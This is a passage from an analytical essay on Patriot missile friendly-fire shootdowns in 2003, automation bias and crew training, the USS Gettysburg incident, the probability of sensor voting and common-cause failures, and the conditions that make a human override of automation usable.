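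## Patriot crews' training, trust in the system and later reforms

### The Patriot Vigilance study

The inquiries into the two shootdowns examined who did what in the control stations. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of the Army's air defence school, asked more broadly how his branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost bound to happen. US Patriot units had engaged 11 targets during the war, and two of those engagements, or 18 percent, ended in fratricide, the mistaken killing of one's own or allied forces. Vane thought that crews lacked vigilance, did not take in what their displays showed, and had an "absolute trust in automation". In an email that reached the Army Research Laboratory, he described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

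Hawley led the laboratory's response, later known as the Patriot Vigilance study. During the summer and autumn of 2004, his team read the inquiry boards' documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate. The team built a causal model that went back through Patriot's 25-year history, because Vane did not want another step-by-step account of the shootdowns. They briefed Vane that October, and Hawley published a summary in 2007.

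This method can identify plausible causes but not measure how much each one mattered. The team had only two accidents to study, and the general who asked for the study already regarded them as nearly inevitable. Hawley's summary also does not compare the crews who fired with those who held their fire. The officers of Alpha Battery, for instance, had presumably had the same kind of training, yet they checked the flight data on the second Hornet and did not fire.

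### From automation to unquestioning trust

The model starts with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate a function, and users adopt it, without working out how this changes the operator's job. Patriot's operators were left with whatever the computer could not handle. Nobody had established exactly what those tasks were, whether people could perform them, how to train for them, or how reliable the crew and the computer would be together.

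One of the operators' remaining tasks was to catch the computer's mistakes. Several operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and warnings about it did not reach the training courses or the units' procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots and MCAS, although it tested part of the problem in a simulator.

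Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 made the errors easier to ignore. Hawley describes the attitude that followed as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Units still believed Patriot would not misidentify an aircraft as a missile.

Their training did little to correct this belief. Instructors taught crews to fight an air battle much as they taught them to set up the equipment, as a series of steps to master. Evaluators graded the crews on those steps, so good marks convinced both crews and commanders that the crews were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

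In a 2003 briefing obtained by Government Executive, the Army's lessons-learned centre found that tactical control officers had trained mainly to deal with ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the sky had "atrophied". It also found that the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key battery and battalion posts.

The last step in the model is automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine. People stop monitoring the machine closely and follow its recommendations when they have to make a decision. Hawley's team warned against blaming the operators too much, who had done what the Army taught them. Upgrades had gradually changed their job from operating the weapon to supervising it.

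The evidence is strongest for the model's claims about training and mislabelling. The Army's board, too, criticised the training, and the exercises of 2000 and 2002 confirmed that Patriot could mislabel friendly aircraft. Unquestioning trust explains the Tornado shootdown better than the Hornet's, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired on the basis of a label on their screen. In the Hornet case, the fatal mistake was probably about which mode the batteries were in. Teaching crews to doubt the computer's labels would not have prevented that mistake, but more practice with the firing modes might have.

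### Hawley's 1992 warning

Hawley had foreseen this kind of accident in 1992, while working on automated command and control for the air defence community at Fort Bliss. After reviewing the research on how people supervise machines, he concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He made his case in an unpublished paper, the first version of *The Human Side of Automation*, and to the people who developed the system and its training, but by his own account he "got nowhere".

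Hawley summarised the main points of the published version in 2017. People are bad at staying alert when nothing unusual happens for hours. If a machine works well for a long time, they begin to skip checks. Operators who no longer do a job themselves are slower to notice a fault and take over. They also need to know how the machine reaches its decisions, so automation often means they need more training. After the 1991 war, however, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

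After the shootdowns, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told Hawley that the 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". That is generous, since Hawley himself says that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make with a system but are very weak at predicting when or how often. Readers outside the Army also have to rely on his account of the original text, because the published version dates from 2005. But even an imprecise warning gave the Army a reason to test whether crews could catch a wrong label, and such a test would have cost little compared with the system itself.

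Hawley's best-known conclusion from this history is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is effectively fully automatic. The operators can still refuse to fire, but this does not help if they cannot recognise a wrong recommendation. If they approve everything the computer proposes, semi-automatic mode produces the same launches as automatic mode after a slight delay.

The claim is too strong for a crew that hesitates, because hesitation prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode. It does apply to crews who have learned to fire quickly on the computer's recommendation, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had.

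By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for supervising a complex automated system, and thought that doing it reliably might be too much to ask of people. If he is right, better training can reduce these errors but cannot make the operator a dependable safeguard, so the Army would also have to limit where and when it uses the automation.

### The Defense Science Board's wider diagnosis

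The Defense Science Board studied the same question from August 2003 to June 2004 and agreed with Hawley that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also found that encrypted IFF performed poorly and that air defence systems did not share information, faults that no Patriot crew could have corrected.

The main systems in 2003 were Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis warships. The Board found that the communication links, the means of matching tracks from different sensors and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there". Planners nonetheless tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged data and agreed on which reports referred to the same aircraft. Philip Coyle, then still at the Pentagon, had already reported in 1995 that the services' systems used different message formats, standards and methods of matching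 tracks. The Army's 2003 briefing called communications a "choke point" and noted that some units did not have continuous access to the shared air picture.

The Board also described how unusual the conditions were. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries in the region, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

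Data sharing fills a gap in Hawley's model, because even a well-trained, sceptical crew needs other information to check the system's label against. The battery that shot down the Tornado had very little. Sharing helps only if one source can reveal errors in another. In the Hornet case, the batteries and their battalion exchanged reports, but each report of a missile made the others seem more credible. A track from an AWACS aircraft or an Aegis ship would have been more useful, because it would have come from a different type of radar in a different place.

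The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. In an unclassified extract from its full report that Hawley quotes, it called for practice on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". It still wanted to keep automation. It judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" and expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time. Such a war makes greater human control harder to exercise, but it also makes mistakes about aircraft more likely. In its public summary, the Board did not explain how crews should manage both.

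### Authority to fire and the Fire Coordination Center

The quickest reform came during the war. After the Hornet was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Until then, units could fire in self-defence without asking anyone, as the crew that shot down the Tornado had done.

Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Patriot fired no more missiles during the invasion, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting, so the rule was never tested in the situation where it would have been most dangerous. It was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

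The Army's own main reform was the Fire Coordination Center, a larger command post at the battalion. Its designers borrowed the idea from the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, where a team brings together data from many sources. If the concept worked, the centre would decide whether to fire, instead of the usual small crews at the battery and battalion. The Army was in effect admitting that it could no longer rely on "two people inside a van". But the centre had to give its staff a better picture of the sky quickly enough to stop a ballistic missile, and a larger team can easily take longer to decide.

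The Army also prepared new software, called Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. It decided to test the software and the new command post together.

### The test in which the errors returned

The test unit trained from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006. Hawley's team, which was evaluating the human side of the test, became alarmed well before the test began. The unit was completing its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews were not reaching the required level of performance. Instructors gave too little attention to air battles, set low standards and provided poor feedback afterwards.

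During the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost network connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched wrongly. Hawley saw many of the same human errors as in Iraq, with similar results.

The test is good evidence that the package as a whole had not solved the problem, but it cannot show which part failed. The new command post might have worked with a better-trained unit, or even an expert unit might have failed with the new software. Test planners made this harder to judge by rewriting events to work around the crews' weaknesses. Hawley calls a test like this "hollow" because it meets the requirement to hold a test but reveals little about the system. The Army Evaluation Center did conclude that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared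 them for.

Hawley's team nevertheless came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, which would let the Army field the software and fix its problems later. The formal request for release mostly left out the human errors and the poor training.

Army rules contributed to this outcome. If a test revealed an equipment fault, the responsible manager had to submit a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator tracked progress. If the fault was in training, the evaluator could inform the training command but could not require a plan. The Army also treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the system's performance. For years, developers had dismissed human errors as training problems to deal with later, and Hawley found that most of these problems never received any attention.

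### What remained uncorrected in 2017

Ten years after his first summary, Hawley credited the Army with several changes, the most important being its acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. He also listed what the Army had not done.

| Weakness in 2003 | Changes by 2017 | What Hawley still found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Crews trusted the computer's labels | Instructors encourage trainees to question a label and teach them how to check it | In tests, similar errors still occur, especially when events depart from the script |
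| Training relied on drills | Courses include incidents like those of 2003 | Most changes are additions to old courses, and training is not substantially longer |
| Inexperienced soldiers held key posts | Hawley mentions no lasting change | Soldiers leave these posts before they become truly proficient |
| Batteries could fire on their own judgement | More people oversee each engagement decision, and the Air Force must approve it | Approval can take longer than a ballistic missile allows |

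The short time soldiers spend in these posts is probably the most serious remaining weakness, because skill matters most in situations that drills do not cover. Checking a label also takes skill, and a soldier who has learned the procedure but rarely used it may be unable to complete it in under a minute.

Hawley gives no error rates, so it is unclear from his account whether mistakes had become less common since 2003, but he does show that the Army had not eliminated them. The Board had expected MEADS, a partly European system with three radars per battery and better connections to other air defences, to replace Patriot's components by about 2015. Patriot was still in service in 2017, and Hawley saw the same weaknesses in the development of its successors. Most evaluation still came at the end, when there was rarely time or money to change the design.

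### USS Gettysburg and a human decision to fire

Late on 21 December 2024 Greenwich time, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed its target just after the two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet, and everyone survived. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

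The case is a useful test of the reforms proposed for Patriot because people made the decision to fire. The Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser, so its captain had the kind of combat information centre that the Army had used as a model, and a much larger team than a Patriot battery has.

The circumstances resembled those of 2003. The strike group had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had replied with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Navy expected. The cruiser's team mistook the returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, several sources of information that could have corrected the error were missing or faulty:

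- The ship's IFF equipment was not identifying friendly aircraft properly, and the sailors on watch did not know this.
- Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had failed repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.
- The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage until shortly before the launches so that its helicopter could land.
- A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

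The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the team had relied on an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working (Air Force Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025). This resembles the trust that worried Vane, but the sailors trusted their equipment to recognise friends. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Together, these beliefs made an unidentified object near the carrier look much more like an enemy missile than it should have.

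Training also contributed. The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, and had entered the area on 18 December. One official complained that their two-day joint exercise left no time to repeat anything that went wrong. In its own summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" (people speaking up firmly when a commander is making a mistake) on the cruiser.

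The response to the first warnings was also slow. At 23:25 the strike group's staff lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both launches came within about a minute of 23:25, so only a nearly instant order could have prevented the second one. The rest of the delay left the third aircraft at risk.

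Bad data explains the false identification, since a working IFF system would have identified the jets. But the investigators found that even with the faults, the decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain, and that others could have prevented it at several levels. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the combined effect of the equipment faults and lack of practice.

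This judgement may benefit from hindsight, as Hawley said of the Army's board. The captain had to decide quickly under attack, and his team did not tell him that the IFF was faulty. However, the ship's IFF and Link 16 problems had lasted for weeks, so he and his superiors had time to plan for them before the attack. The public cannot fully assess the finding because the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions.

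The Gettysburg case therefore supports Hawley on training and the Board on data, but weakens the argument for relying on more human control. Requiring an operator to approve each launch can prevent the kind of unintended firing that probably killed the Hornet pilot in 2003, but it helps much less when the whole team believes the same false information. A larger command centre helps only if its members have practised together and are willing to contradict the person in charge.

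In response, the Navy found that the IFF software fault affected other ships across the fleet. It spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and began 15 training initiatives. Officials said some of the software work was still under way when they released the investigation.

### Friendly-fire losses in the Gulf in 2026

Official investigators have not publicly attributed any aircraft loss in the 2026 Gulf fighting to a friendly ground-based battery. The closest case is the loss of three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, local time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that all six crew had ejected safely. It did not specify the weapon and said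 the cause was still under investigation.

"Air defences" can include fighter aircraft. Unnamed people familiar with the initial reports told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The defence publisher Janes called the claim uncorroborated. The case is therefore not yet evidence about Patriot or any other ground-based system.

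A US F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December after another American aircraft targeted it by mistake, Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Central Command identified the shooter as an aircraft, which rules out a ground-based weapon, but has not yet explained why the crew fired.

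## The arithmetic of false and missed activations

Several remedies proposed after these accidents check one source of data against another. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two vanes, and the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot batteries to have access to other forces' radar tracks. Simple probability shows how much such a check helps, which errors it makes more common, and why it helps far less when both sources can fail together.

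### One, two or three sensors

Suppose a system should act only when some quantity, such as the angle of attack, is dangerously high. Let *p* be the probability that a sensor reads high when the true value is normal, and *q* the probability that it reads normal when the true value is high. Assume for now that the sensors fail independently, so a fault in one doesn't make a fault in another more likely.

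With one sensor, the probability of a false activation is *p* and that of a missed activation is *q*. A system with two sensors might instead act when either reads high. In safe conditions, it then stays inactive only if both read correctly, with probability (1 − *p*)². The probability of a false activation is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*². The system misses a real danger only if both sensors fail to detect it, with probability *q*².

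If the system acts only when both sensors read high, a false activation requires two false readings (*p*²), but one failed sensor is enough to miss a danger (2*q* − *q*²). With three sensors and a majority vote, a false activation requires at least two false readings. The probability of exactly two is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) and the probability of three is *p*³, for a total of 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Likewise, the probability of a missed activation is 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

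The table uses *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01. Both values are illustrative and do not describe any real sensor.

| The system acts when | False activation | Missed activation | False, per million safe occasions | Missed, per million dangerous occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reads high | *p* | *q* | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Either of two reads high | 2*p* − *p*² | *q*² | 1,999 | 100 |
| Both of two read high | *p*² | 2*q* − *q*² | 1 | 19,900 |
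| Two of three read high | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ | 3 | 298 |

A second sensor makes one kind of error much rarer and roughly doubles the other. It takes a third sensor to reduce both.

The last two columns count different things, and dangerous occasions are usually much rarer than safe ones. If one occasion in 10,000 is dangerous, a million occasions include only 100 dangerous ones. A single sensor would then cause about 1,000 false activations and miss one real danger.

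The same trade-off exists in industrial plants, where automatic systems close valves if the pressure rises too far. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives a general rule for systems that act when *M* of *N* sensors indicate a hazard. A false activation requires *M* false readings, and a missed activation requires *N* − *M* + 1 failures. Ye, a safety consultant, thinks engineers are often so preoccupied with missed activations that they neglect false ones. False activations reduce safety even in a plant where shutting down is the safe state. Operators who no longer trust a system may bypass it, and every restart is another chance for human error.

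### When two sensors disagree

If one sensor reads high and the other normal, at least one of them is wrong, but the readings alone do not show which. The designer has to decide in advance whether the system will act when this happens. Acting when either sensor reads high (the either-of-two rule) produces more false activations, while acting only when both do (the both-of-two rule) produces more missed ones.

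A designer can still estimate which sensor is more likely to be wrong. The probability that the sensors disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*) in safe conditions and 2*q*(1 − *q*) in dangerous ones. With the values above, a disagreement is about ten times as likely in dangerous conditions. But if only one occasion in 10,000 is dangerous, about 999 of every 1,000 disagreements happen in safe conditions. Not acting on a disagreement is then nearly always correct, but in the rare dangerous case it could lead to disaster if the system was the only protection.

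When its two sensors disagree, a system can either wait until both indicate danger or switch itself off. If it waits, a sensor stuck at a high reading leaves it dependent on the other one. It can still respond to a real danger, but a false high reading from the second sensor will also activate it. The redesigned MCAS switches itself off, which gives up its protection but removes the risk from a second false reading.

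### Faults that sensors share

Two sensors of the same type often share a design and a maintenance crew and operate in the same weather. A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several sensors together. The usual model represents such failures with one number, β, the fraction of a sensor's failures that come from a shared cause.

The probability *p* then splits into a shared part, β*p*, and an independent part, (1 − β)*p*. A system that needs both of two sensors to read high acts falsely with a probability of about

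β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The second term is tiny if *p* is small, so the result is approximately β*p*. In this model, adding more sensors of the same type does not reduce β*p*, so duplicates can cut false activations by a factor of at most 1/β compared with a single sensor.

Until recently, the oil and gas industry took its values of β mostly from expert judgement and nuclear plants. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Among 1,746 instruments that measure pressure, temperature, level or flow, they found 112 failures that automatic checks had not detected, 32 of which were part of a shared-cause event. They suggested a β of 15 percent for such instruments, where an industry handbook had used 6 percent. This lowers the maximum benefit of duplication from a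 factor of about 17 to less than 7.

Applied to the illustrative sensors, a β of 15 percent gives these results:

| The system acts when | False, independent faults only | False, 15% shared | Missed, independent faults only | Missed, 15% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reads high | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Either of two reads high | 1,999 | 1,849 | 100 | 1,572 |
| Both of two read high | 1 | 151 | 19,900 | 18,402 |
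| Two of three read high | 3 | 152 | 298 | 1,715 |

The figures are again per million safe or dangerous occasions. The both-of-two rule now prevents about 85 percent of a single sensor's false activations, down from the 99.9 percent it had seemed to prevent. It also causes slightly fewer missed activations than before, because a shared fault counts as one missed activation, while two separate faults would count as two.

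Ye's own formulas use failure rates, which also bring in how long a fault lasts. Suppose each sensor begins to read falsely high λ times per hour, and mechanics repair it after *T* hours on average. One of two sensors fails at a rate of 2λ, and the other then fails before the repair with a probability of about λ*T*. For a both-of-two system, the rate of false activations is

2(1 − β)²λ²*T* + βλ

KNKT counted one failure per million hours for the 737 MAX sensor. At that rate, with a repair time of ten hours and a β of 15 percent, independent faults in a pair of sensors would cause a false activation about 1.4 times in 100 billion hours, and shared faults would cause one about 1.5 times in ten million hours. The rate from independent faults is far below the certification limit for catastrophic failures, but the rate from shared faults is above even the limit for hazardous ones. An engineer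 who left out shared faults would think the pair of sensors was about 10,000 times safer than it was.

The true value for angle-of-attack vanes could be much lower than 15 percent, because a bird strike usually damages only one vane. The Norwegian figure also comes from instruments that failed to respond when they should have, and Ye warns that β may be different for false activations. Hauge and colleagues found that β varied greatly between installations, some of which had no shared failures for certain types of equipment.

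### Two stuck sensors on an Airbus

Shared faults do occur in angle-of-attack sensors. On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao in the rain with 109 passengers. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, one sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees during the climb, and a minute later a second stuck at 4.6.

The A321 has three of these sensors and uses a vote to reject a faulty one. The two stuck sensors agreed, so the computers discarded the only correct reading, according to the security company Pen Test Partners. The aircraft began to descend just below 31,000 feet. The crew took about a minute to stop the descent, at roughly 27,000 feet, and later landed safely, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau.

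An angle of attack of about 4 degrees is harmless at low speed, but the limit that triggers the aircraft's automatic stall protection falls as the Mach number rises, so a constant reading can exceed it just because the aircraft is flying faster. In December 2014 Airbus warned operators that if two or three sensors stuck at the same angle, the protection could keep pushing the nose down even with the pilot pulling back, according to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*. As an immediate remedy, crews were to switch off two of the three air data units, which disables the protection.

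The timing is strong evidence of a shared cause. If each sensor failed independently once per million hours, the chance that one of the other two would fail within a minute of the first would be about one in 30 million.

The same kind of fault can also cause a missed activation. An Airbus A320 crashed on 27 November 2008 while its crew performed low-speed checks, killing all seven people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, and water got into at least two of the three and later froze. The frozen sensors could not register the rising angle as the aircraft slowed. Majority voting among the sensors protected neither aircraft, because most of the sensors were wrong in both cases.

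### What the second report on the Hornet was worth

The Patriot crews near Karbala treated a second report much as a voting rule would, although their batteries had no formal rule. According to Central Command, a report from another battery made everyone more confident that they were all detecting one real missile.

That confidence depended on the labels being independent, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose a new track is 1,000 times as likely to be an aircraft as a missile, and a battery's computer labels a real missile correctly 99 times in 100 but mislabels an aircraft as a missile once in 1,000. One missile label then multiplies the odds of a missile by 0.99/0.001, or 990, which makes them about even. A second, independent missile label multiplies them by 990 again, raising them to nearly 1,000 to one.

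If half of all false labels come from causes the batteries share, the second battery will repeat a false label from the first about half the time. Its report then multiplies the odds of a missile by only 0.99/0.5, or about two, raising the probability from 50 percent to 66 percent. If nine-tenths of false labels come from shared causes, the probability rises to just 52 percent, though the crews would see the same two matching symbols in every case.

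Two Patriot batteries ran the same software, with the same broad criteria for recognising missiles, and Postol suggested that their radars may have been creating false echoes for each other. A history by the Army's air defence command in the region offers some support for interference as a cause. The command described a "cluttered cyberspace" in which electronic signals confused radars and radios. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the command said this could have contributed to the mistaken interception of the US fighter.

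Interference also caused Patriot's launches at non-existent missiles in 1991. According to the Department of Defense, an Army official admitted in September 1992 that stray signals from other American equipment had triggered them. The signals came from radar aircraft, jamming pods, test equipment and airport radars, and Patriot was vulnerable to them because of software flaws and a radar that was open at the back. This precedent makes interference in 2003 more plausible but does not prove that it happened on 2 April. One source could also affect several batteries, since a signal from an aircraft overhead can reach every radar below it.

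An American E-3 radar aircraft was a much more independent source. It had tracked the two Hornets and reported them as friendly as they flew into Patriot's coverage, according to CNA (2018), a US research organisation that works for the Navy. Patriot was also tracking them, but as unknown objects, and did not link its tracks to the E-3's. If an E-3 mistook a missile for a friendly aircraft only once in 1,000 times, its report would have divided the odds of a missile by about 1,000, far outweighing a second battery's label.

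The value of the E-3's report depends on what the batteries had detected. CNA agrees with Central Command that Patriot misclassified the aircraft itself. If so, a friendly label would have directly contradicted the missile label. If the supposed missile was a separate false track, as Hawley later said, the report would only have shown that a friendly aircraft was close to it, which would still have been a good reason to wait.

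Crews also had trouble contacting other batteries to compare what they saw. Riggs, the television reporter, found that soldiers had only malfunctioning mobile phones for this, according to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a post on Military.com.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

Even a very reliable rule for recognising missiles will cause a large share of mistaken engagements if nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Suppose there are *F* friendly flights, each with a probability *e* of a mistaken engagement, and *M* missiles, all of which the batteries engage. The share of engagements that are mistakes is then

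*Fe* / (*Fe* + *M*)

Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two allied aircraft during the 41,000 coalition sorties of 2003 (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), or one per 20,500 flights. Those two shootdowns were among the 11 engagements that Hawley counts, so 18 percent of the decisions to fire were wrong.

With only nine real missiles, keeping errors below 1 percent of engagements would have required the expected number of errors to be below 1/11, because (1/11) / (1/11 + 9) is exactly 0.01. Over 41,000 sorties, that is less than one error per 451,000 sorties. The system's error rate would have had to be less than 1/22 of its actual rate.

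The requirement is much easier to meet in a war with more real targets. At a 2026 symposium reported by the defence news site TWZ, a speaker credited US Army air defences with engaging 125 ballistic missiles in the 12-day war between Israel and Iran, and more than 1,200 missiles and drones in Operation Epic Fury, the later US campaign against Iran. Those totals cover several weapons besides Patriot. The table combines them with the 2003 figures of 41,000 sorties and two errors, purely as an illustration:

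| Real engagements | Share of engagements that are mistakes | Sorties per error needed for a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18% | 451,000 |
| 125 | 1.6% | 32,000 |
| 1,200 | 0.17% | 3,400 |

The same two aircraft are lost in every row. A low share of mistaken engagements can therefore simply reflect a large number of real targets, with no reduction in the risk to pilots. At one error per 20,500 sorties, someone who flew 30 missions would have had about a 1 in 700 chance of being shot down by a Patriot. The Air Force's statistical summary of the war, also titled *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, lists seven manned coalition aircraft lost to enemy fire. Six were helicopters, so the Iraqis shot down one coalition aeroplane, compared with two shot down by Patriot.

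Requiring a second battery to confirm each missile would probably not have reduced errors 22-fold. If β is the share of false labels that come from causes common to both batteries, confirmation can reduce errors by a factor of at most 1/β, so a 22-fold reduction would require a β of no more than about 4.5 percent. With a β of 15 percent, the expected number of errors would fall from 2 to about 0.3, which is still 3 percent of engagements. Batteries with the same software may have had a much higher β.

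Confirmation would also have caused missed activations, partly because it takes time. The Arms Control Association reports that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's shortest-range missile, the FROG-7.

The record on missed activations is less clear than the official score of nine out of nine suggests. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and Patriot did not engage 14 of them. Four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army command did not officially explain the other nine, but implied that at least three were not heading for anything that needed protection. Patriot's miss rate therefore ranges from zero, if none of the remaining six were proper targets, to 6 out of 15, or 40 percent, if all of them were. Patriot brought down no cruise missiles, which fly low and are easy to confuse with aircraft, so a rule that excluded more aircraft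 could have made this weakness worse.

### What the 2003 numbers cannot measure

The number of sorties is a poor measure of how many chances Patriot had to make a mistake. A transport aircraft might never have come near a battery, while a fighter could have passed several on the way out and again on the way back. If each of 41,000 flights had passed each of 60 batteries once, Patriot would have observed friendly aircraft about 2.5 million times, in line with the Defense Science Board's estimate. The error rate would then be one per 1.2 million observations. With the U.S. Army's count of 54 batteries, the total would be about 2.2 million observations.

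Other ways of counting flights make the record look worse. The Air Force summary counts 41,404 sorties over 30 days, excluding special forces and Army helicopters. Fighters and strike aircraft like the two that Patriot shot down flew about 20,200 of these, and for those flights alone the rate is one mistaken shootdown per 10,100 sorties. Both shootdowns happened in the first half of the 30 days. Patriot fired no more missiles after shooting down the Hornet, so later flights were hardly exposed to the danger.

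The number of shootdowns also understates how often the computer mislabeled tracks. Riggs reported that false missile tracks appeared "hundreds of times" before and during the invasion, according to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms*. Even 200 false tracks would have outnumbered the nine missiles Patriot engaged by more than 20 to one. The figure comes from a journalist and includes an unknown number of tracks from before the war. If it is roughly right, crews and procedures kept nearly all the false tracks from leading to a launch, and the computer alone was far less reliable than the shootdown rate suggests.

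Two events are also a very small sample. If errors occurred at random and at a constant rate, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from one error per 5,700 sorties to one per 170,000. The interval for the share of engagements that were mistakes would run from about 2 to 52 percent. A constant rate is doubtful, because commanders changed the procedures after the Tornado was lost and the two shootdowns probably had different causes.

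The sample is still large enough to rule out some claims. If Patriot had made only one error per 451,000 sorties, the chance of two or more errors in 41,000 sorties would have been about 1 in 260.

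## Human override and the cost of stopping or acting wrongly

Comparing several sources cannot catch an error that they all share. Both MCAS and Patriot relied on people to catch such errors and gave them controls to stop the automatic action. The cutout switches did cut power to the stabilizer trim motor, and Patriot crews could refuse to fire, but these overrides did not prevent the crashes or the shootdowns.

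### What a usable override needs

An override is usable only if the person knows that the machine has acted, can tell that the action is wrong, and has enough time to respond. The control must also work in the circumstances, and its effect must last until the danger is over.

To meet the time condition, a person must notice the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and move the control, and the control must take effect, all before harm becomes unavoidable. Boeing's three seconds was an estimate of the time needed. The minute that the Patriot crew had before firing on the Tornado was part of the time available.

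The override succeeds only if all five conditions hold, so it can fail often even when each condition is likely to hold. If each one holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones do, the override succeeds about 59 times in 100 (0.9⁵).

The table scores the original MCAS and the two shootdowns. The Hornet column is based on the best-supported account, an automatic launch after an order to ready the launchers.

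| Condition | MCAS | Patriot, Tornado | Patriot, Hornet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the machine has acted | Partly: the trim wheel turned, but the stick shaker may have drowned it out | Yes: the crew launched the missile themselves | Late: nobody had meant to fire yet |
| Can tell it is wrong | Poorly: no warning named the angle of attack | No: a missile symbol, no IFF reply and little outside information | Poorly: a speed display was available, but two batteries reported the same missile |
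| Has time | Partly: one crew recovered after 3 minutes 40 seconds, while two others crashed | Partly: about a minute | No: perhaps under ten seconds after launch |
| Control works | Partly: the column did not stop MCAS, and the hand wheel could be too stiff to turn | Yes: the crew could hold fire | Partly: an abort was possible, but only in flight |
| Control stays in force | Trim switches no, cutout switches yes | Yes, if the system could not fire without the crew | No: readying the launchers removed the block |

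All three columns score badly on recognising the error. In the Tornado's case the other conditions largely held, so a better abort switch would not have helped the crew.

### Experiments on monitoring automation

Psychologists have studied the recognition problem since the Second World War, when radar operators on long patrols were missing echoes. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours. Twelve times every half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second, and performance declined only slightly after that.

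The watchers in Mackworth's vigilance experiments had nothing else to do and saw a signal every few minutes. A Patriot crew may wait weeks for the system to mislabel an aircraft, so staying vigilant is probably harder for them, although a real war also gives them a stronger reason to pay attention.

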